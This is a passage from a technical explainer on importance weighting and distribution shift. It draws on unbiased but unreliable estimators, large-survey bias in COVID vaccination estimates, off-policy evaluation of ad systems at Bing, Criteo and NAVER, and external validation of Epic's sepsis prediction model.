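Suppose every elephant weighs 4 tonnes, so the true total is 200. The estimate is 4.04 tonnes if the draw picks Sambo and 19,600 tonnes if it picks any other elephant. The average estimate is 0.99 × 4.04 + 0.01 × 19,600 = 200 tonnes, consistent with the proof. But each individual estimate is either about 2% of the true total or 98 times as large.

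One reply is to use a self-normalised estimate, which divides by the sum of the weights in the sample instead of by N. With a single elephant the sampling weight cancels, so the estimated total is 50 times the elephant's weight, which is the owner's own method. This estimator is slightly biased in small samples, but its estimate of a mean can't fall outside the range of the data. In the hospital audit, if a draw had 110 routine records instead of 100, a model that is always wrong would have an estimated error rate of 109% with Horvitz-Thompson and 100% with the self-normalised estimator.

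Another option is to use the old records. A ratio estimate multiplies the old total by the ratio of the weighed elephant's current weight to its old one. The difference estimator starts from the predicted total and applies the Horvitz-Thompson weights only to the prediction errors. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) uses this estimator with a model's predictions in place of old records. It remains unbiased, and good predictions keep the errors small, but a large weight can still magnify a small error badly. If each elephant weighed 3.8 tonnes three years ago, the estimate is 190.2 tonnes if Sambo is weighed but 190 + 0.2 × 4,900 = 1,170 tonnes if any other elephant is.

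The main fault is the design. Horvitz-Thompson estimates vary least when the selection probabilities are proportional to the values, but this plan made Sambo 4,851 times as likely to be picked as an elephant of similar size. If the statistician had made the selection probabilities proportional to the old weights, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate would have equalled the ratio estimate, and it would have been exactly right if all the elephants had grown by the same percentage. For an error rate, the equivalent is to give higher selection probabilities to the cases that the model is likely to get wrong.

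Basu's example shows that an unbiased estimate can be bad, because unbiasedness is a property of the average over all possible draws and the owner has only one draw. Known probabilities are still useful in larger samples. The bound above gives no meaningful guarantee for the circus, where n = 1 and κ = 98, but the estimate from a survey with thousands of people and no tiny selection probabilities will usually be close to the true value.

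### When people decide whether to answer

The chance that a person ends up in a survey's data is the chance of being invited times the chance of responding if invited. The survey's designer controls only the first, and nobody knows the second, which can be small. The Household Pulse Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs online, had a response rate of 6.4% in January 2021 and 7.4% that spring, according to *Reasons for COVID-19 Non-Vaccination from 2021 to 2023*.

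COVID-19 vaccination gave statisticians a rare chance to measure survey error, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was counting the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared estimates from three surveys between January and May 2021 with the CDC's count of adults who had received at least one dose.

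| Survey | Responses | Where respondents came from | Error in mid-May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Random sample of active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Random sample of households with a known email address or mobile number | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | Standing panel recruited by post | 4 points |

Harvard (2021) reported that by the end of May the Delphi-Facebook survey estimated vaccine uptake at 70%, while the CDC's figure was 53%. The CDC's count is imperfect, but even if it was off by 5% either way, the survey's error would still be between 14 and 20 points. Both large surveys sent their invitations at random, so the bias came from who was missing from their lists, who chose to respond, and possibly how truthfully they answered.

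The smallest survey did best, but small surveys are not always better. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two missed the CDC figure. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2024) found that the larger survey was also less accurate in India, where a Facebook-based survey with a median of 25,000 responses overestimated uptake by 37 points on average, compared with 14 points for a designed survey with a median of 2,700.

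### An exact formula for the error

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an identity that splits such an error into three factors. Let sᵢ now be 1 if person i's answer is in the data, however it got there, and let f = n/N be the share of the population in the data. Write avg for an average over the whole population. The sample mean is avg(s·y) / f, and f is itself avg(s), so

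sample mean − population mean = [avg(s·y) − avg(s) · avg(y)] / f = cov(s, y) / f

A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations. The standard deviation of s is √(f(1−f)), because s is either 0 or 1. Substituting gives

error = ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ

where ρ is the correlation between being in the data and the value y, and σ is the standard deviation of y in the population. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. The identity is pure algebra and holds for any sample, random or not, provided the recorded values are correct. It also covers a test set that someone has picked from the target population by hand. If y marks the model's mistakes, then ρ is the correlation between being in the test set and being a case that the model gets wrong.

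In a simple random sample, ρ is zero on average and its typical size is 1/√(N−1), or about 0.00006 for the 255 million adults in the US. For the Delphi-Facebook survey in May, f is about 0.001, the middle factor is about 32 and σ is about 0.5, so an error of 0.17 means ρ is about 0.01. That is substantial because, with so small a fraction of adults in the data, ρ could not have exceeded 0.03 even if only vaccinated people had answered.

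The error can also be expressed as the size of a simple random sample with the same typical error. For a sample of m people, that error is σ/√m, which equals 17 points when m is about 9. Bradley and colleagues likewise put the survey's effective sample size below 10 in April, when it was collecting 250,000 responses a week. The usual effective sample size, which accounts only for the precision lost to unequal weights, would be about 170,000.

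Dividing Meng's error by the standard error of a simple random sample leaves √(N−1) × ρ, so the same correlation produces a larger relative error in a larger population. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 for Trump voters in a large 2016 election survey. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, are about as accurate as a random sample of 400. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found a correlation of −0.003 for Trump voters in a 2024 poll, and the relative error for these voters again grew with state population.

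Nobody can calculate ρ from the data alone, because everyone in the data has s = 1. Bradley and colleagues could calculate it only because the CDC had published the actual vaccination rate.

### Why weighting on demographics did not remove the bias

All three surveys weighted their respondents to match the population by age and gender, but Delphi-Facebook did not weight by education or race. In late March, people with no more than a high-school education made up 21% of its weighted sample, compared with 39% of US adults, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. This imbalance accounts for only part of the error. Applying the Household Pulse's vaccination rates by education to the education mix of the Delphi-Facebook sample and to that of US adults gives estimates about 3 points apart, but the Delphi-Facebook estimate was 11 points too high at the time. The Household Pulse weighted by both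 education and race, and its estimate was still 14 points too high in May.

Demographic weighting relies on the covariate shift assumption that within each group, such as women over 65 in Ohio, people who respond are vaccinated at the same rate as people who don't. If half of a group is vaccinated and vaccinated people are twice as likely to respond, two thirds of the group's respondents will be vaccinated. Every respondent in the group gets the same weight, so weighting doesn't change that share. Bradley and colleagues suggest political partisanship and rural residence as possible causes of this bias, since both are related to vaccination and probably to who responds. Neither of the large surveys asked about partisanship or weighted by geography below the state level.

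Recruitment seems to have mattered more than the choice of weights. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one wave of the Axios-Ipsos survey using only age and gender, its error rose by 1 point, to 2, compared with 11 for Delphi-Facebook. Ipsos also gives tablets and internet access to panel members who lack them. Only 21 people in that wave were in this group, but excluding them raised the estimate by half a point.

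A survey can weight its responses to match an official count of the outcome, if one exists. The AP-NORC survey has done this for vaccination since June 2021, so its error on that question is zero by design. The weighting does not guarantee zero error on questions without an official count.

### Why more responses made the intervals worse

If vaccinated adults are about twice as likely as others to end up in the data, a survey will estimate a vaccination rate of about 69% when the true rate is 53%. Inviting ten times as many people makes the usual confidence interval about a third as wide but leaves the estimate at about 69%. A larger test set from the source population likewise narrows the interval without correcting the estimate for the target population.

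The Delphi-Facebook survey's reported design gave a 95% interval of roughly ±0.2 points in May, around an estimate that was 17 points too high. The Axios-Ipsos intervals were more than ten times as wide and contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. A larger biased sample makes its users more confident in the wrong answer, which Meng calls the big data paradox.

### What the large survey could still measure

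Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, defended the Delphi-Facebook survey, which they helped to run. They accepted that it overestimated vaccination, but said its purpose was to track trends and compare places, which it can do if the bias is about the same everywhere and changes slowly. They also objected that Meng's correlation, when calculated from the total error, does not separate biased selection from false answers.

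Their evidence on comparisons between states is fairly strong. In late March, when eligibility was limited and most states had similar rates, the survey's ranking of states agreed only weakly with the CDC's. By early May the rank correlation was about 0.8, where 1 means the same order. In their simulations, a random sample needed nearly 4,000 people to match the survey's ranking in late March, and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer. A random sample of ten people could not rank 50 states. As with the rebuilt ImageNet, the order was preserved much better than the level.

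The case for using the survey to track trends is weaker. Within each state, its estimates rose along with the official ones, but too fast. Its national error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so the bias was not constant. This could have happened even if people's willingness to respond stayed the same. Early in the year, vaccination depended largely on eligibility, but later it depended more on personal choice, which may have been more closely related to whether someone answers a survey.

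## Testing a new ad placement rule on old logs

A company that runs an automated system has some of the survey designer's freedom, because its own software decides what each user sees. A search engine, for instance, chooses which ads go on each results page. To learn how many clicks and how much revenue a new rule for choosing ads would bring, its engineers can run an A/B test, which applies the new rule to a random share of users and the old rule to the rest. But that requires fully implementing the new rule and typically takes a couple of months. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) tried to estimate the effects of such changes from pages that Microsoft's search engine Bing had already logged.

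Researchers call this off-policy evaluation. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, here the ads on a page. The logging policy, which was running when the data was collected, produced the source distribution, and the new policy would produce the target distribution. Researchers usually estimate a reward, such as clicks, so higher is better, but the mathematics is the same as for a loss.

An ad placement rule is harder to test on old data than an image classifier. Developers can run a new classifier on stored images because the correct label doesn't depend on which model is running. But a user's clicks depend on the page they see, so if the new rule would have shown a different ad, the log does not contain the user's response to it.

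Comparing pages within the log can also mislead. Bottou and colleagues picked 2,000 Bing pages where the top ad had a low predicted click rate and 2,000 where it had a high one. Users clicked the second ad on 6.2% of the pages with a low-rate top ad and 7.5% of those with a high-rate one, which made a strong top ad seem to help the ad below it. But the comparison reversed when they also split the pages by the second ad's predicted click rate. Clicks on the second ad were then lower under a high-rate top ad, at 4.8% versus 5.1% where the second ad's predicted rate was low, and 15.6% versus 18.1% where it was high. The likely reason is that people who want to buy something click more on every ad, and their queries also bring up ads with high predicted rates. The user's intention is an unmeasured confounder, and other unrecorded causes could reverse the result again.

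### The factors that cancel

Bottou and colleagues describe the ad system with a causal graph, in which arrows run from each cause to its direct effects. The user's intention u leads to a query x. The query and the advertisers' stock of ads v determine the eligible ads a and their bids b. Statistical models then compute the scores q, which include predicted click rates and reserves, the minimum values an ad must reach to get a given position. The ads, bids and scores determine the layout of the page s and the price of a click c. The user sees the layout and produces clicks y, and the clicks and prices give the revenue z. The joint distribution is a product with one factor for each step, except that steps with the same causes share a factor:

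P = P(u,v) · P(x|u) · P(a,b|x,v) · P(q|x,a) · P(s,c|a,q,b) · P(y|s,u) · P(z|y,c)

A new way of computing scores replaces P(q|x,a) with some P\*(q|x,a) and leaves the other factors alone. In the ratio of the new joint distribution to the old one, everything else cancels:

weight = P\*(q|x,a) / P(q|x,a)

Multiplying each logged page's clicks by its weight and averaging gives an estimate of the clicks per page under the new scores. Nobody at Microsoft knew P(y|s,u), which describes how users respond to a page, but it is one of the factors that cancel. The label rule cancels in the same way under covariate shift.

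The cancellation depends on the absence of certain arrows from the graph. Users never see the scores, so it is safe to assume that scores affect clicks only through the layout. The graph also has no arrow from today's page to tomorrow's user, and this assumption is more doubtful. People who see too many irrelevant ads can learn to ignore ads, and advertisers change their bids when their results change. Bottou and colleagues call the absence of such effects the isolation assumption. Their estimates therefore describe what would have happened if neither users nor advertisers had reacted to the new rule.

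The denominator causes a different problem when the software computes scores by a fixed formula. For any query and set of ads, one value of q then has probability 1 and all others have probability 0, so a new formula that gives different scores has no overlap with the log. The company therefore has to add randomness. Because its own software draws the random numbers, the company knows the probabilities exactly, and the draws cannot depend on the user's intention or any other hidden cause.

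### Randomising the reserves on Bing

The experiment concerned the "mainline", the space above the search results, where users notice ads more than in the sidebar. Lower reserves let more ads into the mainline. Bottou and colleagues asked what would have happened if Bing had multiplied all its mainline reserves by a constant ρ. For each page in the experiment, the software drew a random multiplier m from a log-normal distribution, so the logarithm of m follows a bell curve. The average multiplier was 1, and 95% of the draws fell between about 0.5 and 1.7. The experiment collected 22 million pages over five weeks.

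Each page's weight is the density of its multiplier when the average is ρ, divided by the density when the average is 1. For example, ρ is 0.82 for an estimate of the effect of lowering reserves by 18%. A page that drew a multiplier of 0.7 then gets a weight of 1.6, and a page that drew 1.3 gets 0.41.

The estimates are curves that show the percentage change in mainline ads, clicks and revenue per page as ρ varies, with 95% intervals. As a check, Bing lowered reserves by about 18% on a second group of pages over the same weeks. All three measurements agreed closely with the estimates. The intervals widened sharply once ρ left the range that the random multipliers covered. The revenue estimate was the least certain, because a few very competitive queries command high prices.

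Randomising the reserves slightly increased the number of mainline ads compared with a third group of pages that had no randomisation, but there was no significant difference in clicks or revenue.

This is good evidence that the weights work for a modest change. It does not test the isolation assumption, because Bing assigned each page view to a group at random. The same person could see pages from every group, so users could not get used to any one group's reserves.

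The engineers can use the same log to test many placement rules, which is an advantage over an A/B test. Someone searching for "car insurance" is worth more to advertisers than someone searching for a principle of philosophy, so the engineers might want a different multiplier for each kind of query. They can estimate the effect without collecting new data by putting a different ρ in each page's numerator.

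### Why an unbiased estimate can still be useless

If overlap holds and the weights are correct, the weighted average is unbiased, but as Basu's elephants showed, that does not make it accurate. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection*, derive its variance. For n independent points with loss L, weight w and target risk R, writing E_S and E_T for averages over source and target:

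variance = (1/n) · ( E_S[w²L²] − R² ) = (1/n) · ( E_T[wL²] − R² )

The second step uses one factor of w to turn the source average into a target average. If the n points came directly from the target, the variance would be the same expression without the w. Weighting therefore increases the variance when the points that matter in the target are rare in the source and have large weights.

The effective sample size is the number of unweighted points that would give an average with the same variance as the weighted sample. Suppose the losses have the same variance σ² everywhere, unrelated to the weights. A weighted average that divides by the sum of the weights then has a variance of about σ² · E_S[w²] / n. An unweighted average of m points has variance σ²/m, so the effective sample size is about m = n / E_S[w²].

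Take a source that follows a standard bell curve, N(0,1), and a target of the same shape centred on μ. The ratio of the two densities is

w(x) = exp(μx − μ²/2)

and averaging its square over the source gives

E_S[w²] = exp(μ²)

| Distance μ | E_S[w²] | What 10,000 source points are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 3,679 |
| 2 | 55 | 183 |
| 3 | 8,103 | 1 |

Every input has positive density under the source, so overlap holds and the estimate is unbiased in all four rows. But at μ = 3, 24% of the target lies above 3.72, where a source sample of 10,000 has only one point on average. About 37% of such samples have no points there. Their weights average about 0.76 instead of 1, so a model that is wrong on every input would seem to have an error rate of 76%. Occasional samples with a point far to the right, which gets a very large weight, bring the average over all samples up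 to 1.

This is hard to detect from the sample, because the inputs that contribute most to E_S[w²] lie around x = 6, and only about one source point in a billion is larger than 6. An effective sample size computed from the observed weights will usually be too high, and a confidence interval based on their spread will usually be too narrow.

The same formula applies to the Bing experiment because the logarithm of its multiplier follows a bell curve. Changing the average multiplier from 1 to ρ moves that curve by ln(ρ)/0.3 standard deviations. If reserves are 18% lower, the 22 million pages give an effective sample size of about 14 million. That falls to about 106,000 if reserves double and to only 33 if they triple.

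Rare large weights also skew the distribution of the estimate. Kouw and Loog simulated a source and a target that were bell curves with the same centre, with the source three quarters as wide as the target. With two data points per sample, about twice as many samples underestimated the target risk as overestimated it, and the overestimates were larger. The imbalance faded as the samples grew to 64 points. They note that the skew reverses if the source is wider than the target, so that most samples overestimate the risk. An estimate that is usually too low makes a new policy look worse than it is if the quantity is a reward, but makes a model look better than it is if the quantity is a loss.

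### A bound based on the second moment

In 2010, Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, turned the average squared weight into a guarantee. For a fixed model, a loss between 0 and 1 and known weights no larger than M, with probability at least 1 − δ:

target risk ≤ weighted error + 2M·ln(1/δ)/(3n) + √( 2·E_S[w²]·ln(1/δ)/n )

In the example from the first section, type A inputs had a weight of 2/9 and type B inputs a weight of 8, so E_S[w²] is 6.4. With 10,000 points and δ = 0.05, the margin is 6.4 percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the largest weight, gives 9.8 points. Without weights, it gives 1.2.

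The possible gap between the weighted error and the true error unavoidably depends on the second moment of the weights, E_S[w²]. Cortes and colleagues prove a lower bound for any family of models that includes one that is always wrong. Under mild conditions, there is some fixed chance that the weighted error of at least one model in the family differs from its true error on the target population by at least √((E_S[w²] − 1)/(4n)).

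When two bell curves have different centres, the weights have no upper limit, so the bound above gives no guarantee. Cortes and colleagues prove another bound that needs only a finite second moment, E_S[w²], with a margin that shrinks somewhat more slowly as n grows. But E_S[w²] is infinite if the source is a bell curve less than about 71% as wide as the target. They also trained classifiers with weights, which learned the task fairly quickly when the source was 75% as wide as the target but still had an error close to 50% with 5,000 training points when it was 30% as wide.

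### Clipping the weights

Bottou and colleagues discard large weights and then work out how much that could affect the result. They first choose a limit R and set every weight of R or more to zero. The theory calls for choosing R beforehand, but in practice they use the fifth-largest weight in the data. The remaining weights give an estimate of the clicks that the new policy would get in conditions that are well explored in the log.

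Next, they average the clipped weights. Over the whole source, the unclipped weights average 1, so if the clipped ones average 0.9, the log has poorly explored conditions that make up 10% of the target. Nobody knows the reward there, but it must lie between 0 and some maximum M. If Ȳ is the expected value of the clipped estimate and W̄ the expected average of the clipped weights, the true value Y\* satisfies

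Ȳ ≤ Y\* ≤ Ȳ + M · (1 − W̄)

This is the inner interval, and its width reflects a lack of exploration. More pages from the same experiment would improve the estimate of W̄ but would not close the gap between W̄ and 1.

The outer interval reflects the limited number of pages. The data give only an estimate Ŷ of the clipped value, with a margin ε that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The average clipped weight Ŵ has its own sampling margin ξ. Putting everything together gives

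Ŷ − ε ≤ Y\* ≤ Ŷ + M · (1 − Ŵ + ξ) + ε

The names come from the graphs, where the inner interval is a shaded band and the outer one adds a margin on each side. If the margins are wide, the engineers should keep the experiment running. If the band is wide, they should change the randomisation to cover more of what the new policy would do.

Suppose again that the source in the two-type example has no type B inputs, and count each correct answer as a reward of 1. Type A has a weight of 0.2, so the weights average 0.2 and the weighted accuracy is 0.2 × 95%, or 19%. The inner interval runs from 19% to 19% + 80% = 99%, the same range as in the first section, where the analyst assumed nothing about type B. The clipped estimate remains valid without overlap, but the interval may be too wide to be useful.

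The limits also help when engineers search many policies for the best one. The highest weighted estimate may belong to a policy that the log barely covers. Bottou and colleagues recommend choosing the policy with the highest lower limit instead, and treating a high upper limit as a reason to explore further.

### Weighting by what the user saw

The analyst can shrink the inner interval without new data by using more of the causal graph. Suppose a page would have had the same ads in the same places for any multiplier between 0.8 and 1.5. Then the user's clicks cannot depend on which of these values the software drew. But if ρ is 2, the ordinary weight is 0.02 for a page with a multiplier of 0.8 and 2.2 for an identical page with a multiplier of 1.5.

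Bottou and colleagues replace these with the probability of the layout under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. In this example, 21% of draws from the new distribution fall between 0.8 and 1.5, compared with 66% from the old one, so every such page gets a weight of 0.32. Pages with no eligible ads get a weight of exactly 1, because no multiplier could have changed them. On the same 22 million pages, these weights extended the range of reserves for which the estimates were accurate.

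The scores also affect revenue through the price of a click, so the weights for revenue have to use the layout together with the prices of the clicked ads. A model that predicts clicks can narrow the outer interval further if the analyst applies the weights only to the model's errors, which is the idea behind doubly robust estimators.

### Self-normalised weights at Criteo

A common alternative to clipping is the self-normalised estimate from the section on surveys, which for a reward r is

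Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Dividing by the sum of the weights usually gives an estimate that varies less than the plain one but is no longer exactly unbiased, although Cortes and colleagues show that the two kinds of weights are close in large samples if the second moment is finite. The estimate also hides a lack of exploration, because it treats the unexplored part of the target as if it were like the explored part, which is how the source without type B gave an accuracy of 95%. Bottou and colleagues reject the estimate for this reason.

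In *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) tested both estimates on 103 million banner ads from the advertising company Criteo. Each banner showed one to six products. The logging policy gave each candidate product a score and drew products at random, without replacement, with probabilities proportional to the scores. Every possible banner had some chance of appearing, and the log recorded that chance. To save space, the dataset kept all the clicked banners but only 10% of the others, so the estimates count each unclicked banner it kept ten times.

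A banner's propensity is the product of the probabilities of its choices, so it falls quickly as slots are added, much as the probability of a series of medical decisions falls as the series gets longer. The average inverse propensity was 12 for banners with one product and 3.5 billion for banners with six. The largest single inverse propensity was 2.3 quadrillion.

Lefortier and colleagues then used the log to evaluate a policy that picks products uniformly at random. The average weight should be 1 in every row of the table. Clicks are per 10,000 banners, and the margins are for 99% intervals.

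| Products | Clicks under logging policy | Average weight | Random policy, plain estimate | Random policy, self-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.6 | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 48.0 ± 6.3 | 48.8 |
| 2 | 52.6 | 0.93 ± 0.05 | 39.6 ± 10.6 | 42.5 |
| 3 | 64.3 | 0.86 ± 0.09 | 62.4 ± 58.9 | 72.6 |
| 4 | 141.1 | 0.88 ± 0.39 | 90.3 ± 12.6 | 103.0 |
| 5 | 126.0 | 0.37 ± 0.12 | 58.6 ± 49.2 | 157.3 |
| 6 | 90.6 | 0.51 ± 0.07 | 48.2 ± 21.1 | 95.2 |

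The average weight was too low in every row, and five of the six intervals exclude the correct value of 1. We would expect this from the bell-curve example. Overlap holds, but the banners with the largest weights are so rare that even millions of impressions contain too few of them. The data also understate the variance, so the intervals are too narrow.

For banners with five products, random choice would get less than half as many clicks as Criteo's own system according to the plain estimate, but 25% more according to the self-normalised estimate. The self-normalised estimate is hard to believe, since random choice did worse with one product, where the estimates are most reliable. The plain estimate is not trustworthy either, because about 60% of the total weight is missing. Lefortier and colleagues warn that self-normalised estimates can "fail catastrophically" in such cases, and restricted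 their comparison of learning methods to banners with one product.

With one product, the estimates were precise enough to be useful. The best policy that learned from the propensities had an estimated 58.0 ± 3.4 clicks per 10,000, compared with 53.5 for the logging policy on the same test data. A policy trained only to predict clicks had 48.4.

### Logs without randomisation

Many companies do not randomise. In a typical ad auction, the ad with the highest score always wins. *Breaking Determinism* (Yeom, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) shows that the plain weighted estimate then gives a page a weight of 1 if the new rule picks the same ad as the old one, and 0 otherwise. The new rule can therefore never look better than the old one, because the estimate counts only clicks the old rule already got. Suppose the old rule got 50 clicks on 1,000 pages, and the new rule agrees with it on 800 of them,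 which had 40 clicks. The estimate for the new rule is 40 clicks per 1,000 pages, whatever users would have done on the other 200.

Yeom and colleagues at the South Korean internet company NAVER look for randomness in the competition instead. An ad wins if it has the highest score in the auction, and the highest competing score varies from one auction to the next. They sort scores into bins and estimate how often the highest competing score falls in each. They use these frequencies to approximate each ad's propensity as the chance that the highest competing score falls in the ad's own bin, given that it is not in a lower one. They use self-normalised weights and cap the largest 1% of them.

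In a simulated auction with six new bidding strategies, the typical error in the estimated change in click rate was 356 percentage points for plain weights, 20 for self-normalised weights and 5 for self-normalised weights with the cap. Cortes and colleagues found no benefit from capping when they trained classifiers with exact weights, and capping the largest 1% made the results worse. They expected capping to help less when the large weights are correct than when they come from estimation errors. NAVER's weights are approximations, so the two results are compatible.

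NAVER also compared the method's estimates with the results of a two-week A/B test of two click prediction models. The method got the direction of the change in click rate right on 13 of the 14 days (92.9%), compared with 11 for a method that assumed a standard shape for the distribution of competing scores. Typical errors were about the same size for both methods. A two-day difference is weak evidence that the first method is better. NAVER now uses the estimates to screen new models. It cancelled the A/B test of one model that scored badly, so it has no measurement to check that score against.

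The approximate propensities do not restore overlap, because the old rule still had no chance of showing the losing ads. The method also assumes that auctions with similar scores are alike in other ways that affect clicks. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores ad type and user attributes.

In ranked lists, the randomness needed to test a new policy can come from the users. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, consider a site that always shows a given user the same list. They prove that the plain estimate is too low by exactly the reward the new policy would earn from lists the old one never showed. Their alternative weights each item by its chance of a click under the new policy divided by its chance under the old one. In one of their examples, an item near the bottom of the old list has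 a 20% chance of a click and the new policy would raise this to 48%, so its weight is 2.4.

The method works if every item that users might click under the new policy had some chance of a click under the old one. Outcomes after a click, such as purchases, must also not depend on the other items in the list. A model has to supply the click probabilities for lists nobody has seen, so the estimate is only as accurate as the ratios from that model. Tanaka and colleagues tested the method on data from a video app, with simulated clicks. It had a lower error than the standard methods but was still noticeably biased when both policies were deterministic. Each list held only six of the ten videos, so the other four had no chance of a click.

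*Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) addresses fixed logging and entirely new actions by using logs from other domains, such as countries where the policy differed. A model can also be used to predict the rewards of untried actions, but *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) warns that this can produce a narrow interval around a badly biased estimate when overlap is limited. A richer model can reduce the bias, but the width of the interval does not show whether it has.

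### Bounds, differences and better logs

All of these substitutes replace missing data with an assumption. Someone unwilling to make one can report a range, as Bottou and colleagues did with the inner interval. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) argues that such a range is the correct answer when overlap fails, not a weakness of the method. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) uses the same approach for treatment effects, combining an estimate for the people who could have received either treatment with the best and worst possible outcomes for everyone else. The range is informative if the second group is small compared with the effect in the first.

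Analysts can also change the question. *DOLCE* (2025) describes methods that replace the target policy with one that the log covers. This is useful if the company would be happy to run the replacement, but it does not evaluate the original policy. Or analysts may only need to know which of two policies is better. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) shows that the difference between two policies' values can be identified even when neither value can. Suppose both policies would show the same untested ad on 20% of pages and differ only on pages where the log has good coverage. The unknown reward from the untested ad is the same for both, so it drops out of the difference.

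For future policies, a company can plan its randomisation in advance. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) studies how to do this when the company may not yet know which policies it will test. Covering more actions makes later estimates more accurate, but it also exposes real users to those actions. The formula for bell curves gives an idea of this trade-off on Bing. Doubling the experiment's spread on the logarithmic scale would have raised the effective sample size of the 22 million pages from 33 to about 1.3 million for estimating the effect of tripled reserves. But the middle 95% of multipliers would have ranged from about a quarter to 2.7, so many more users would have seen pages with far too many or too few ads.

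## Moving a clinical risk model to a new population

The patients in a clinical risk model's data are there because they fell ill near a hospital that worked with the developer. Nobody records how likely each patient was to be included, whereas an advertising company can look up how likely its software was to show each page. A hospital that adopts the model therefore can't look up the weights that would make those patients represent its own.

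The Epic Sepsis Model shows how far performance can fall. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. More than half of US hospitals use medical-records software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released the model, which scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

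In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on their hospital's records. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, and which would be 0.5 if scores were assigned at random.

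University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic's information sheet gave its sepsis model an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but researchers measured 0.63. The 95% interval was 0.62 to 0.64, so sampling error cannot explain the gap. The model raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709). Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It also added little to what the staff already knew, because it identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

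### What differed between development and use

Epic developed its sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Michigan's patients came from one academic medical centre several years later. The model's performance seems to depend on the mix of patients. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients.

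The definition of sepsis also differed. Epic counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria closer to those of Medicare and the CDC. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides had defined the onset of sepsis differently. But the same patient record can count as sepsis under one definition and not the other, and reweighting the patients cannot correct for this change in the labeling rule.

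Clinical practice affected the inputs too, because the first version of the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, and doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a test of how much this mattered in 77,000 adults at the same hospital. The AUC was 0.87 with scores from the whole stay, 0.62 with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 with only scores from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

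All three figures come from the same model, hospital and patients. The fall from 0.87 to 0.62 is larger than the gap between Epic's stated AUC and the one measured in 2021. A difference in timing could therefore account for that whole gap, though these studies do not show that it did.

### Evaluations of later versions

Many hospitals kept using the first version. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested it on 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston in 2023. Alerts preceded only 14.7% of the sepsis cases in their six-hour analysis. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun. Most of the patients were Hispanic or Black and had low incomes. The researchers thought these patients probably differed considerably from those whose data Epic had used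 to develop the model.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which uses decision trees instead of a regression formula and can be tuned by each health system on its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. To compare the systems, they found the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each.

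| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Threshold for 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The first version had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 at the same four systems, so the new version is clearly better. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, which this time is close to the outside results. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, the AUC fell by no more than 0.03 at any system.

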